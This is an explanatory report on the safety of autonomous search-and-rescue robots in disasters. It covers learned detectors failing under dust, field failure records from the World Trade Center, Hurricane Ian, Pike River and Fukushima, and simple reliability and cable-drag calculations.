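# The safety of autonomous search-and-rescue robots in disaster environments

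## What rescue robots do, and why unforeseen hazards matter more in a disaster

A search-and-rescue robot is a mobile machine that looks for people, or gathers information for human searchers, in places too dangerous, tight or remote for a person to search. These robots may drive, walk, fly, swim or crawl like snakes. In *Rescue bots*, Donaldson traces the field to two disasters in 1995, the Oklahoma City bombing and the Kobe earthquake, which drew Robin Murphy in the United States and Satoshi Tadokoro in Japan into the work. Small robots first searched rubble at the World Trade Center in 2001. In *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, Murphy's non-profit group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), says it has since counted robots at 50 or more disasters.

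Robots still play a small part in rescues. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela on June 24, 2026, nearly 30,000 first responders and about 137 search dogs worked in the ruins (Gonzalez and Freitas, 2026, *Four-legged heroes*, CNN). A team from Carnegie Mellon University brought three snake robots, according to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*.

### The machines and their jobs

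Ground robots do the close work, mostly on tracks or wheels. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a 2019 survey by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, contrasts these robots, which are stable and easy to plan for but need an unbroken path, with legged robots, which can step over gaps if they can perceive a safe place for each foot. Size matters a great deal inside a rubble pile. According to Murphy in Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021), published after an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, search cameras reach at most about 18 feet (5.5 metres) into debris, while ground robots have gone more than 60 feet (18 metres). Snake-like robots suit the tightest gaps, but some move by pushing against the walls around them, so they have nothing to push on in a wide space.

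Drones give rescuers a view of the site from above and can enter upper floors that can no longer be reached by stairs. A fire chief in Rome told Delmerico and colleagues that Italian fire brigades flew more than 2,000 drone missions between 2015 and 2017. In Venezuela, a Mexican rescue brigade used drones in areas still too dangerous for people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Drones Aid Earthquake Rescue Efforts in Venezuela* (2026). Marine robots include surface boats and tethered underwater vehicles. Underwater vehicles are the most common robots in Japanese fire departments because they let a brigade search below the surface without trained divers.

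Besides searching for people, rescue robots can make maps that help protect rescuers. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments*, by Surmann, Daun and colleagues, describes how the German Rescue Robotics Center flew commercial drones over Erftstadt during the floods of July 2021, where the river had torn away part of a residential district. Software turned the photographs into elevation models, and models from consecutive days showed that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres. This left the broken edge of the ground with less support, so commanders pulled their crews back 100 metres. Robots also inspect damaged structures, either before anyone enters or afterwards to find out why they burned. Delivery is less developed. Murphy said in 2021 that a ground robot could in theory carry water and medicine to a survivor, but no team had yet found a living person with one.

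### Who controls the robot

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot chooses its own movements while a person sets goals and can intervene. For example, *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on driving ground robots remotely over rough terrain, describes an operator who configures policies and steps in for exceptional cases. A fully autonomous robot would have no supervisor.

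Real robots combine human and automatic control. In Venezuela, a person steered the snake robot with a video-game controller and rescue workers watched its camera feed for signs of life, while software only coordinated its body segments.

A German case shows how much operators still do themselves, even when better software is available. In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant, and two weeks later staff discovered an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in one of its reactors. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators sent in a tracked robot to turn a valve that would admit an inert gas. They controlled every movement from more than 200 metres away, using the robot's three built-in cameras. Their team owned a sensor module with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and navigation software, but did not use it because it had no protection against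 the corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up over that distance in the time available.

In 2026, operators typically control ground robots remotely with some programmed help, while aerial robots fly more automatically with a pilot in charge. Many searches use no robots. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers in Virginia. They describe urban searches as still largely manual, with fleets of ground robots not yet in wide use.

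Having a human drive the robot doesn't guarantee safety, since human error accounted for 51 per cent of the failures in the disaster deployments Murphy's group could find. Remote driving also depends on a radio link, and collapsed concrete blocks radio signals. IEEE's *Rescue robots* gives this as the reason research has moved towards robots that handle the low-level driving themselves. In 2022, the German centre sent a tracked robot through a burned apartment building in Essen, where usable Wi-Fi was available for an estimated 70 per cent of the time. When the Wi-Fi dropped out, the operator lost the 3D map and the other assistance functions. The robot could also drive to set waypoints on its own, but the team left that function off because it doubted the control system would cope with loose ground.

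### Where learning enters, and what distribution shift does

A learned component is a part of the robot's software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or simulated experience instead of writing it by hand. Learned components are most common in perception. A research drone at the German centre runs neural networks that pick out people in laser, colour and thermal images. In locomotion, learning can produce the controller that turns a desired direction into motor commands, and researchers have used trial-and-error algorithms to let a legged robot adapt after losing a limb. Route planning may also involve learning. A planner typically gives each patch of ground a score for how risky it looks, then picks the path with the lowest total. Some planners minimise the average score over the worst outcomes, or cap the probability of failure. In each case the plan depends on the accuracy of the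 scores, which may come from hand-written rules about slope and height or from a network trained on earlier terrain.

A component trained on data reflects the conditions under which that data was collected. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the component is used. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training set.

Dust gives a clear example. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, fine-tuned three person detectors on drone footage in which actors play injured or lost people in clear daylight. They measured recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds. On clean test images, with 1,097 people in them, recall was between 0.88 and 0.89. Then they added synthetic dust of the kind that hangs over a collapsed building, using a standard model of haze:

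I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

Here J is the clear picture, t is the fraction of its light that gets through the dust, and A is the brown glow of the dust. At the thickest dust setting, where about a quarter of the light gets through, recall fell to between 0.05 and 0.16. The detector that scored highest on clean images found roughly 977 of the 1,097 people in those images, but only roughly 64 at the thickest setting.

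In smoke with almost the same measured contrast as the dust, that detector had a recall of 0.39. An engineer who had tested it in smoke and assumed that dust would have a similar effect would have overestimated recall nearly sevenfold. The detectors mostly still placed their boxes correctly on the people they found but missed the rest, so their output for a frame full of missed people was the same as for an empty frame.

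The study is a preprint by two authors at a high school. It uses synthetic dust whose thickness they did not match to any real incident, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the exact figures. A cruder test on real photographs also suggests that darkness impairs detection. One of the detectors found 2 of 759 people in 300 night images, though these were city scenes that also differed from its training data in other ways.

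More training data would help, but Nihal, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application*, note that recording and labelling real disasters is costly and that photographing people in distress raises ethical concerns. They instead pasted cut-out human figures onto photographs of fires, floods and rubble. *Casualty Detection from 3D Point Cloud Data* (2018) observed that most methods for detecting people in 3D data assumed someone standing or in a normal pose, whereas a casualty may be lying at any angle. Lichtenfeld and colleagues photographed pliers, a fire extinguisher and a door deformed by the plant fire, and expect standard object detectors to do worse on such deformed objects.

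A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm to people, the robot or the mission. It is unforeseen if it was missing from both the designers' analysis and the training and test data. Distribution shift is a narrower idea because it concerns only the data. Dust, for example, may be missing from a detector's training data, but anyone who has worked on a rubble pile expects it, so a designer can test for it and warn the operator. Hazards that are also missing from the analysis are harder to handle.

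### Why the unforeseen is worse in a disaster

Designers fail to foresee some hazards in any setting. On a factory floor or a public road, they can usually rely on a few general remedies that work even against unforeseen hazards: the machine stops, someone comes to fix it, people nearby step away, and the work is postponed. A disaster produces more unforeseen hazards and weakens all of these remedies at once.

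Unforeseen hazards arise because the disaster has just changed the site. Murphy describes the typical environment as "deconstructed" and says that nobody can simulate the range of things her teams keep encountering. In Essen, one risk to the tracked robot was wire mesh left over from burned-out couches, which few designers would have anticipated. The team knew about it only because parts of the building were stable enough for people to enter first. The site also keeps changing after the initial event. Commercial UAV News reported more than 200 aftershocks in the first two days in Venezuela, each shaking structures that were already weak.

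A factory engineer, by contrast, can analyse a fixed work cell before the robot moves and repeat the analysis when the layout changes. Roads are much less orderly, but they have lanes, signs and maps, and cars do not normally have to climb over obstacles. For rubble, Murphy measures general properties, such as how steeply a void drops and how many turns it makes per metre. These measurements narrow down what a robot may meet, but they do not give a list of specific hazards in advance.

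Stopping, the usual response to a fault, may be dangerous in a disaster. Stopping a factory arm is normally safe, and a car can usually brake and pull over. But a robot that halts inside a ruin remains exposed to falling debris, and perhaps to rising water or the acidic slurry of wet concrete dust that Murphy says eats away at cameras and moving parts. A drone in flight has to hover, fly home or land, and any of these may be the wrong choice for reasons it cannot detect. The choice of fallback behaviour, meaning what the robot does by itself when it detects a fault, therefore needs its own safety analysis.

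A stalled rescue robot is also hard to reach, because it is sent where people cannot go. A technician can walk up to a factory robot, and a breakdown truck can collect a car. At the German plant, the safety radius applied to repair crews too. In a void about as wide as the robot, it cannot turn round and has to reverse out, and if the radio has also failed, nobody can guide it. A tether helps with communication and sometimes with retrieval, but it can snag.

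A person pinned under rubble cannot move out of a robot's way and may be unable to shout a warning. Factory workers, by contrast, are trained, usually stand behind a barrier and can leave, and most pedestrians can step back onto the kerb. Trapped people are also exposed for a long time, since freeing someone takes ten hours on average, by Murphy's figure. The sudden release of pressure can cause fatal shock or kidney failure if the right drugs are not given at the right moment, so a robot that shifts debris or delays the medical preparation could kill the person being rescued.

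Delays in a search for missing people can be fatal, because the chance of a good outcome falls as the hours pass. When a factory line stops, the company loses output, and when a driverless taxi hesitates, the passenger is late. Those consequences are small enough that engineers can make the machine slow down whenever the situation is unclear. Lichtenfeld and colleagues report that their operators needed about ten minutes to cover a short distance to a valve, in poor light and without assistance functions. That delay was acceptable because nobody was trapped inside. It would be harder to accept if there were several voids to search and someone was calling from one of them.

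The last difference is the danger of wrongly reporting that no one is trapped. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that the robots located no survivors but helped crews by establishing that no one was trapped at a site. Crews act on such findings, so a false one could lead them to leave a site where someone is still trapped.

A little arithmetic shows how dangerous. Suppose a commander puts the chance that someone is lying in a certain sector at p, and a drone's detector with recall r flags nobody. If the detector never raises false alarms, the chance that someone is there after all is

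p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If p, the chance before the flight that a survivor is there, is 30 per cent, a blank screen lowers it to about 4.5 per cent with the clear-air recall of 0.89, and moving the crew elsewhere makes sense. With the dusty recall of 0.058, the same blank screen leaves the chance at about 29 per cent, so the commander has learned almost nothing from the flight. Repeated passes would be of limited help, since dust that hides a person once will probably hide them again. A missed survivor may be discovered days later or never, whereas a car's failure to detect a pedestrian usually becomes obvious at once, and a flawed part missed by a factory camera is still there for the next inspection.

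### "It is only hardware"

Rescuers send robots because losing a robot is better than losing a person. At the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in 2007, six miners died underground, and three of the people trying to reach them died later. The price of a robot is small by comparison. Murphy put a ground robot at $50,000 to $150,000 in 2021, and a drone can cost as little as $1,000. One could therefore argue that the way to deal with unforeseen hazards is to buy spare robots. Lichtenfeld and colleagues lean somewhat towards this view themselves when they suggest cheap, "disposable" sensor modules for contaminated sites.

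The reply is right in many cases. In February 2021 the German centre flew drones through a burned-out factory hall in Berlin, among hanging cables and metal, with a high risk of losing one. The fire was out, entry was banned, and the police wanted pictures for their investigation. A crash would have destroyed only the drone. The same is true wherever the space is empty of people, the wrecked robot doesn't block the way, a collision wouldn't disturb anything nearby, and everyone can tell that the robot has failed.

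When any of those conditions is missing, the robot's price no longer indicates how much harm a failure could do. At Crandall Canyon, the search robot went down a borehole 22 centimetres wide. Had it jammed there, it would also have blocked the hole for microphones and air samplers. A robot that slips or forces its way through rubble can shift pieces that structural engineers would move only in a carefully chosen order, for fear of a secondary collapse. In the German reactor building, a dropped tool could have set off the explosion the mission was meant to prevent. The team therefore fixed the tool firmly to the gripper and built an extension so that the robot would not have to make a reach that might have tipped it over. The air from a drone's rotors may also spread hazardous gas.

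People can also be drawn towards danger by the need to protect an expensive robot. On the first floor in Essen, staff kept the robot in sight from what they judged a safe distance, partly to avoid losing it. On the second floor, they doubted the structure would hold, so they used a drone to watch the robot instead.

The objection is weakest when a robot misleads the search, because this can happen without any damage to the robot. For example, a drone flying through dust may wrongly report that a sector is empty and still land undamaged. Anyone who judged safety by counting wrecked robots would consider that flight a success.

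None of this rules out sending a robot. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that in a wide-area search the alternative is often no coverage at all. Murphy normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot into the field, "because you must not make things worse", but she made an exception at Crandall Canyon because the robot was a new combination of existing parts. The commander at Erftstadt had to make a similar judgement without her experience and could not tell whether a robot would help or only get in the way, and the ground robot and the larger drone went unused.

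## How rescue robots have failed in the field, from the World Trade Center to Hurricane Ian

Commanders at the World Trade Center in September 2001 were the first known to have to decide whether to send a robot into a ruin, and they had no earlier deployment to guide them. Murphy (2004) recalls in *Trial by Fire* that rescuers sometimes walked away rather than wait for a robot to start up. The robot teams learned to keep the robots switched on so that they could provide a picture within two minutes of someone pointing at a hole.

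### Eight voids at the World Trade Center

A person drove every robot used on the World Trade Center rubble. Two of the three models, the micro-Tracs and the shape-changing micro-VGTV, were shoebox-sized tracked machines built to inspect pipes and air ducts. Both received power and sent back images through a tether. The third, the Solem, was a 15-kilogram wireless robot designed for bomb disposal. None had an interface that would have let a computer control it. Researchers had written software to detect skin colour, heat and movement, but it ran on an older prototype and the teams had no quick way to transfer it.

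Between 11 and 21 September 2001, rescuers at the World Trade Center called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those shifts, searching eight voids in total. The average run lasted under seven minutes, and the robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble. They found several sets of human remains but no survivors. One robot found a void so promising that rescuers shored it up and went in.

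The World Trade Center rubble posed different problems for robots than an ordinary building collapse. Many of the usual obstacles were missing, because the furniture and carpets had burned away or turned to powder and the steel towers left no big blocks of concrete to climb. Instead, the robots sank into the loose paper that filled most voids, and something covered the camera for an average of 18 per cent of each run. A piece of metal about 6 millimetres thick jammed in the 3-millimetre gap between one robot's track and its body. Another robot lost a rubber track, probably because the heat in the void had softened and expanded it.

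A handler had to tug on the tethers nearly eight times a run to keep them from tangling. One robot, which had found a promising void, caught its tether on reinforcing bars while climbing back from a boiler room and was stuck until rescuers reached it on foot. The Solem robot was controlled by radio and had only a safety rope. Its video broke up for 1 minute 40 seconds, and seven minutes into the run the radio link failed completely while the robot was on its way out, about 10 metres from the entrance. The crew tried to pull it back, but the rope snapped and they never recovered the robot.

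On the night of 18 September, a micro-Tracs broke down inside a hollow steel beam. The team sent a micro-VGTV into the same void, and it broke down too. Two people went back to the convention centre four miles away for a spare robot, and the team used its parts to repair both machines. The team searched for 13 minutes during the 12-hour shift.

Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team, later reviewed the videotapes for operator errors. Drivers of the tethered robots spent about a tenth of their running time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera would automatically cancel out any change. For another 8.9 per cent of an average run, the robot was stranded on top of debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain.

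Those counts omit a more serious error, which is that people watching the video missed human remains. The steel beam where both robots broke down held three sets of remains, all visible on camera. Members of several task forces watched the video repeatedly and identified one set. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape. Murphy could not calculate how often remains were missed because nobody knew how many people the robots had passed.

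### Six to twenty hours between failures

Jennifer Carlson, then Murphy's student, studied how often robots like these break down. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot. One study was of the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests. Carlson's master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), classified 44 failures from 13 studies.

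Her classification first divides failures by source. Physical failures occur in the robot, for example in a track, a sensor, the power supply or the control system. Human failures occur when people design or use the robot. An error in use is a slip if the operator intends the right action but performs it badly, such as by steering into a wall, and a mistake if the intention itself is wrong, such as adjusting headlights that cannot help.

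The classification also records the effect of a failure and whether the robot could be repaired in the field. A terminal failure ends the mission, while a non-terminal failure only delays or degrades it. The track that came off in the heat was therefore a physical, terminal and repairable failure. The loss of the Solem was also physical and terminal, but the robot could not be repaired.

Carlson found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what she counted as a failure. The most common physical sources of failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings. Engineers had also designed and tested many robots' bodies for a narrow range of conditions. In one of her data sets, 94 per cent of the failures halted the robot's task until someone fixed the fault. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*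 (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) cites findings that field robots were unavailable about half the time.

If the failure rate is constant, the chance that a robot runs for t hours without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−t/M)

where M is the mean time between failures. For a two-hour mission, M = 6 hours gives exp(−2/6), or about 72 per cent, and M = 20 hours gives exp(−2/20), or about 90 per cent. A commander would have to expect some kind of failure in at least one mission in ten, and perhaps in more than one in four.

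A constant rate means that a robot is equally likely to fail in any minute of the mission, wherever it is and whatever happened to the previous robot. The two failures in 13 minutes of searching on the night of 18 September fit this assumption badly. Even with M at 6 hours, the chance of two or more failures in that time is about 1 in 1,600. That was the worst of only four shifts, which makes the coincidence a little less remarkable, but a shared cause is still much more likely. Both robots went into the same void, and heat may have damaged both. A second, similar robot is a poor backup when conditions in the void caused the first failure.

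The formula can allow for this if the failure rate varies along the route and the exponent adds it up. Take an invented case in which a robot drives over easy ground for 105 minutes, failing on average once in 20 hours, and then spends 15 minutes in a hot, cluttered void where it would fail once an hour. Its chance of finishing is

exp(−(1.75/20 + 0.25/1)) ≈ 71 per cent

This result is almost the same as before, but about three-quarters of the risk now falls in the last 15 minutes, when the robot is hardest to recover. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) proposed a similar correction, in which mean time to failure depends on operating conditions. Nobody has the data needed to apply it to rubble. Murphy wrote in 2004 that no description of rubble was good enough even to predict how much clearance a robot would need.

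Wear also raises the failure rate over time. According to CRASAR, the last robot at the World Trade Center wore out on 2 October. The 6-to-20-hour range is more than twenty years old, and CRASAR was already describing newer robots as more reliable in 2016, so the range is a poor guide to a robot bought today.

### Where the 51 per cent comes from

The 51 per cent figure for human error is a share of all failures in the Robohub interview, but it has a different base in another interview. In Emergency Management's *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy says that she reviewed 34 disasters for her book *Disaster Robotics*, found 13 terminal failures, and traced about 51 per cent of the cases to human error.

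The 51 per cent figure cannot be a share of 13 failures, because six out of 13 is 46 per cent and seven is 54 per cent. If each failure has one cause, the smallest total that could produce the figure is 35 failures, 18 of them caused by people. Murphy's research papers are consistent with a larger set of failures. *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, her 2019 conference paper, attributes "over 50%" of the failures in robot deployments to human error, citing earlier work and giving no count. The safest reading is that people caused slightly more than half of all the failures she had on record, regardless of severity. If the figure does come from the book, it covers disasters only up to 2013.

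The figure does not measure the share of missions that went wrong. It also does not mean that automation would remove half of the failures, because people were driving most of these robots and so had most of the chances to make errors. Murphy puts much of the blame on designers. She told Emergency Management that when she analysed the human errors, she found that the interface had not given the operator the information needed to make a better decision.

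### Fifty-one errors at Hurricane Ian

Drone use after Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida on 28 September 2022, was recorded in much more detail. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 drone missions from the first four days of flying. The pilots were experienced and came from fire, police, university and insurance squads. Murphy and Manzini had kept the logs themselves while serving as the data managers who received each squad's pictures in the evening.

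Researchers judged each mission by whether incident command got the images it had asked for, in usable form and on time. By this standard, they found 51 human errors. Four missions were never completed, another 27 were delayed or produced poorer results, and three had no errors.

On manual flights, a pilot used the drone's camera view to steer while inspecting damage to bridges and other structures. On autonomous flights, software flew a mapping route and triggered the camera while the pilot supervised. This automation was programmed, and Murphy and colleagues mention no learned component.

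| | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missions (three used both styles) | 20 | 17 |
| All human errors | 26 | 25 |
| Errors in following procedures | 22 | 13 |
| Errors in configuring or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
| Missions not completed | 3 | 1 |

Murphy and colleagues take the nearly even split as a sign that neither style of flying is inherently more prone to error. Their evidence is thin, because most of the errors had little to do with flying. Thirty-five of the 51 came after the flight. The most common error, which they count in 27 missions, was handing in files with the wrong names, and a tired squad can do that however its drone flew. These naming errors still did some harm, since the data managers had to rename everything by hand and incident command got its pictures late for the evening planning session.

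The errors that ended missions were all in configuring or controlling the drone, which was the smaller group of errors. Three autonomous missions and one manual mission are too few to show which style is better. On the manual mission, the squad forgot to switch on recording and, when checking afterwards, did not notice that there was no data.

Flight errors that did not spoil the pictures would also be missing from the logs. Murphy's 2019 paper describes one from Hurricane Michael in 2018, when a squad set its drone to map an area that overlapped a neighbouring squad's. Both aircraft were over the overlap at the same altitude when the neighbouring squad noticed and aborted its flight. If nobody had noticed and the drones had missed each other by luck, both sets of images might have arrived intact.

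### A software bug counted as human error

A bug in the autonomous flight software ruined the other three incomplete missions, one each on 30 September, 1 October and 2 October. The drone flew the correct path and took pictures at the right intervals, but the software had moved the camera after take-off so that it no longer pointed straight down, and none of the images were usable. Each failure meant losing a day of mapping over an area that incident command badly wanted to see.

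Murphy and colleagues coded all three as human error because the squads did not fly the mission again with another available software package. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the error as failing to notice the camera angle during the flight. These are different errors, and missing the camera angle makes the failure to refly almost inevitable, since a crew that believes its images are good has no reason to repeat the flight.

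There is a reasonable case for coding these missions as human error. The camera view was on the pilot's display throughout, the ground is easy to tell from the horizon, and watching for such problems is most of a supervisor's job during an autonomous flight. Murphy and colleagues fear that the pilots trusted the whole system because the navigation was working. For someone training pilots, the missed check is more useful to record than the software bug, because a squad can learn to look at the camera view but can't rewrite a supplier's software overnight at a forward base. The study was also about human error from the start, and it reports the bug openly.

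However, this result depends on how the failures are labeled. All four incomplete missions were coded as human error. If they were coded by what started the trouble, software would account for three and human error for one. Treating the failures as human error leads to more training, whereas a software fault that recurs three days in a row is a reason to stop using the package after the first day. Murphy and colleagues do not report whether anyone warned the other squads.

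Ambiguous failures can also be attributed to human error. At the Kilauea eruption in 2018, a drone twice failed to record images properly on a mapping flight, then worked on the third attempt after the crew had checked every step more carefully. Murphy's team presumed that someone had set it up wrongly. She concedes that it could have been a software error, but the problem never recurred. Her suspicion of the crew was understandable because they had had little sleep, but software was a real possibility too. During Hurricane Harvey the year before, a drone manufacturer had issued a mandatory update that introduced a dangerous bug.

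David Woods, a researcher in cognitive systems engineering, had drawn a general rule from Murphy's earlier case studies and named it "(Robin) Murphy's law of autonomy". It holds that robot systems in the field will be less autonomous than their designers intended, and that this will create or worsen gaps in how they coordinate with the people who have a problem to solve. The camera bug fits this rule well. The software could fly the route but could not reliably aim the camera, and Murphy and colleagues mention no way to detect this except for the pilot to keep looking. Recording the initial fault and the missed chance to recover as separate entries would preserve both facts.

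### Newer data, and the near-absence of learned components

The largest recent set of failure data comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea for science. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 Sentry dives, totalling about 5,400 hours, and counted any departure from the plan as a failure. Failures occurred in 43 per cent of the dives, but only 24 dives (5.4 per cent) ended in an aborted mission, or about one every 225 hours.

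Hardware, software, the environment and people all contributed to the failures, but none caused most of them. Two language models first classified the written dive reports. They agreed on 68 per cent of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Thierauf and Scheutz criticise older schemes for following a single chain of cause and effect, though their own analysis assigned each event only one of four causes.

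Sentry's record suggests that a mature robot with a practised crew can have frequent faults but lose few missions. Expecting the same in rubble would be risky. Sentry makes long, planned dives with the same support team, while a rescue robot may enter a different kind of void every time, with an operator who has not slept.

Very little of this record concerns learned components. The World Trade Center robots had none, and none appear in the Ian logs. Carlson's scheme has no separate category for them. A fall caused by a learned walking controller would probably count as a control-system failure, and a learned detector's failure to spot a survivor might not be recorded at all.

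During the 2015 Blanco River flood in Texas, 21 people were missing along five miles of river and flood plain. Volunteers with drones collected high-resolution images, and researchers tried to use computer vision and machine learning to examine them. In the lecture slides *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy (2019) reports that this did not work and gives the reason as "Different seasons, different vegetation". This is distribution shift, but the slides give no recall or count of false alarms, so we can't tell how badly the software did. Murphy also asks that autonomous systems come with their expected rates of false positives and false negatives.

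## Robots out of reach: Pike River, Fukushima and the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes

When two robots broke down in the same steel beam at the World Trade Center, the team could fetch a third for spare parts and continue. Nobody can do that in a gas-filled mine or a radioactive reactor building, where a wet circuit board or caught cable that a technician might fix in minutes can cut off the only view people outside have.

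People drove all the ground robots in the deployments below. Some robots had programmed functions that made driving easier, but there is no sign that any relied on a learned component.

### Water in the tunnel at Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on New Zealand's South Island. Two men walked out, and 29 remained underground. The only practical way in was a tunnel about 2.3 kilometres long. Rescue teams waited outside because they knew too little about the gas in the mine to rule out another explosion. A robot could go in without risking anyone, and its camera might show whether the tunnel was passable.

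The New Zealand Defence Force supplied bomb-disposal robots. The first drove in on 23 November and stopped after about 550 metres, less than a quarter of the way, when water shorted its electronics. A robot later went further, and its camera showed the helmet of one of the two survivors, with the lamp still lit. On the afternoon of 24 November the mine exploded again, and the police gave up hope of rescuing anyone.

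The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy concluded in 2012 that the 29 men had probably died in the first explosion or soon after it. If so, the breakdown caused no deaths. But on 23 November nobody outside the mine could be sure the men were dead, and the rescuers had few other ways to see inside.

Any miner at Pike River could have told the robot's operators that coal mines are wet. The designers might reasonably have given dripping water little thought, because bomb squads mostly work in streets and buildings. Spraying the robot with a hose before it went in would probably have exposed the weakness.

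Methane was just as foreseeable, and potentially much more dangerous. Ordinary electric motors and switches can spark, which is why equipment for gassy mines needs special enclosures. More autonomy would not have kept the water out, and a robot that could drive itself to the far end of the tunnel would have carried a possible ignition source closer to the gas.

### Quince and its cable

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan without power. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions tore open several buildings. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed to measure radiation and water levels in places where its staff could stay only briefly or not at all.

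Japanese researchers had a tracked robot called Quince that could climb stairs and rubble, but they had not built it for a nuclear accident. *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using Mobile Rescue Robots* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi et al., 2013) describes how they prepared it for Fukushima. They exposed its commercial electronics to gamma rays and found that the parts should last more than 100 hours at the dose rate they assumed. They could not test the radio at Fukushima, so they tested it at Hamaoka, a similar plant. They found that it would be unreliable inside a reactor building, so they added a communication cable. They also added equipment for lowering a water gauge into a flooded basement, while TEPCO staff trained to drive the robot.

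Quince reached the plant on 20 June 2011. On its first mission, four days later, it failed to place the gauge in the basement of Unit 2 because a landing on the stairs was narrower than the team had expected. Over the next few months, it climbed to upper floors in Units 2 and 3 and brought back pictures and radiation readings, sparing workers the radiation exposure of collecting them.

On 20 October Quince climbed to the fifth floor of Unit 2. On the way back its cable failed, apparently after catching on something, and the robot was stranded on the third floor. Operators could no longer send it commands, though its motors may still have worked. TEPCO left it there, and a replacement surveyed the fifth floor the following February.

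The team had foreseen the radiation and poor radio reception and had tested for both. They could also have found out that the landing was narrow, since plant workers had used those stairs for decades and someone could have measured a matching staircase elsewhere. Snagging was a known hazard, because handlers at the World Trade Center had spent much of each run freeing tethers. Nagatani and colleagues accepted that risk because their radio tests had shown that wireless control was worse.

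Later robots went inside the containment vessels, the sealed structures around the reactors. TEPCO had first looked into the vessels in 2012 with an endoscope and a camera pushed in from outside. In April 2015 a shape-changing robot got stuck in Unit 1, and TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it. In February 2017 TEPCO sent a cleaning robot into Unit 2 to clear a rail for a second robot, but withdrew it after about two hours because radiation was spoiling the camera picture. The second robot jammed a track on the debris, and TEPCO abandoned it too. Engineers could foresee debris in the vessel, but not exactly where it had landed or how firmly it had stuck. This is the closest the Fukushima record comes to a hazard nobody could have specified in advance.

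### Cable or radio

A cable can carry power and data where concrete blocks radio, and a strong one can also be used to pull the robot out. Quince's cable carried only communications, so the robot ran on its own battery, and the cable was too thin to haul a heavy machine down a staircase.

Cables also get harder to pull with every corner. If a cable bends around rough edges through a total angle θ, and μ is the friction between the cable and those edges, the force needed to drag it is

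T = T₀ · e^(μθ)

where T₀ is the drag on the cable before the first corner. Suppose that T₀ is 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, and μ is 0.5. After two right-angle turns (θ = π) the robot has to pull with 48 newtons. After four it has to pull with 231 newtons, which is more than the entire weight of a 15-kilogram robot, so its tracks would probably just slip. The same multiplication works against a crew trying to haul a dead robot back. A cable can therefore stop a robot in a twisting void without getting caught on anything.

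Quince avoided most of this drag by carrying the reel itself, so the cable stayed where the robot had laid it. Returning is harder because the reel has to take up the slack at the right speed while the robot retraces its route. If the robot cuts a corner or the reel falls behind, a loose loop can catch on a pipe or slip under the robot's tracks.

A radio-controlled robot avoids these problems, but it can lose contact without warning, as the Solem did at the World Trade Center. Quince's successors kept the cable and added radio as a backup. This seems better for buildings like these, because whatever cuts a cable will not usually block a short radio link from a second robot nearby.

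### Mexico City, 2017

Howie Choset's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University took its snake robots to the sites of two earthquakes nine years apart. The first was the magnitude 7.1 earthquake that struck Mexico City in September 2017. A person steered the robot there, but nobody could have controlled every joint by hand. The body had 16 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and a variety of gaits, including rolling (Carnegie Mellon University, 2017).

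A common way to program a gait is to send one wave along the body:

θₙ = A · sin(ωt + nφ)

Here θₙ is the angle of joint n at time t, A sets how sharply the body bends, ω sets how fast the wave travels, and φ sets how far each joint is out of step with its neighbour. The driver adjusts these three numbers instead of 16 angles. Software can also correct the robot's view. Siegel (2013) reported a test in which search dogs carried snake robots into a mock collapsed building. The picture turned over whenever the robot twisted, until a software fix kept it upright.

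The laboratory packed its robots within 24 hours of the request from Mexico. Matt Travers, who operated them there, described the search in IEEE Spectrum's *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*. The Red Cross needed little persuading that the robot could be useful. Getting to a site was harder, because so many people wanted to help and crowding a damaged building was dangerous. The team spent Friday, Saturday and Sunday with the same Red Cross workers, who used the robot once. The workers used their main tool, a steel plunger for banging on concrete while they listened through microphones, only twice.

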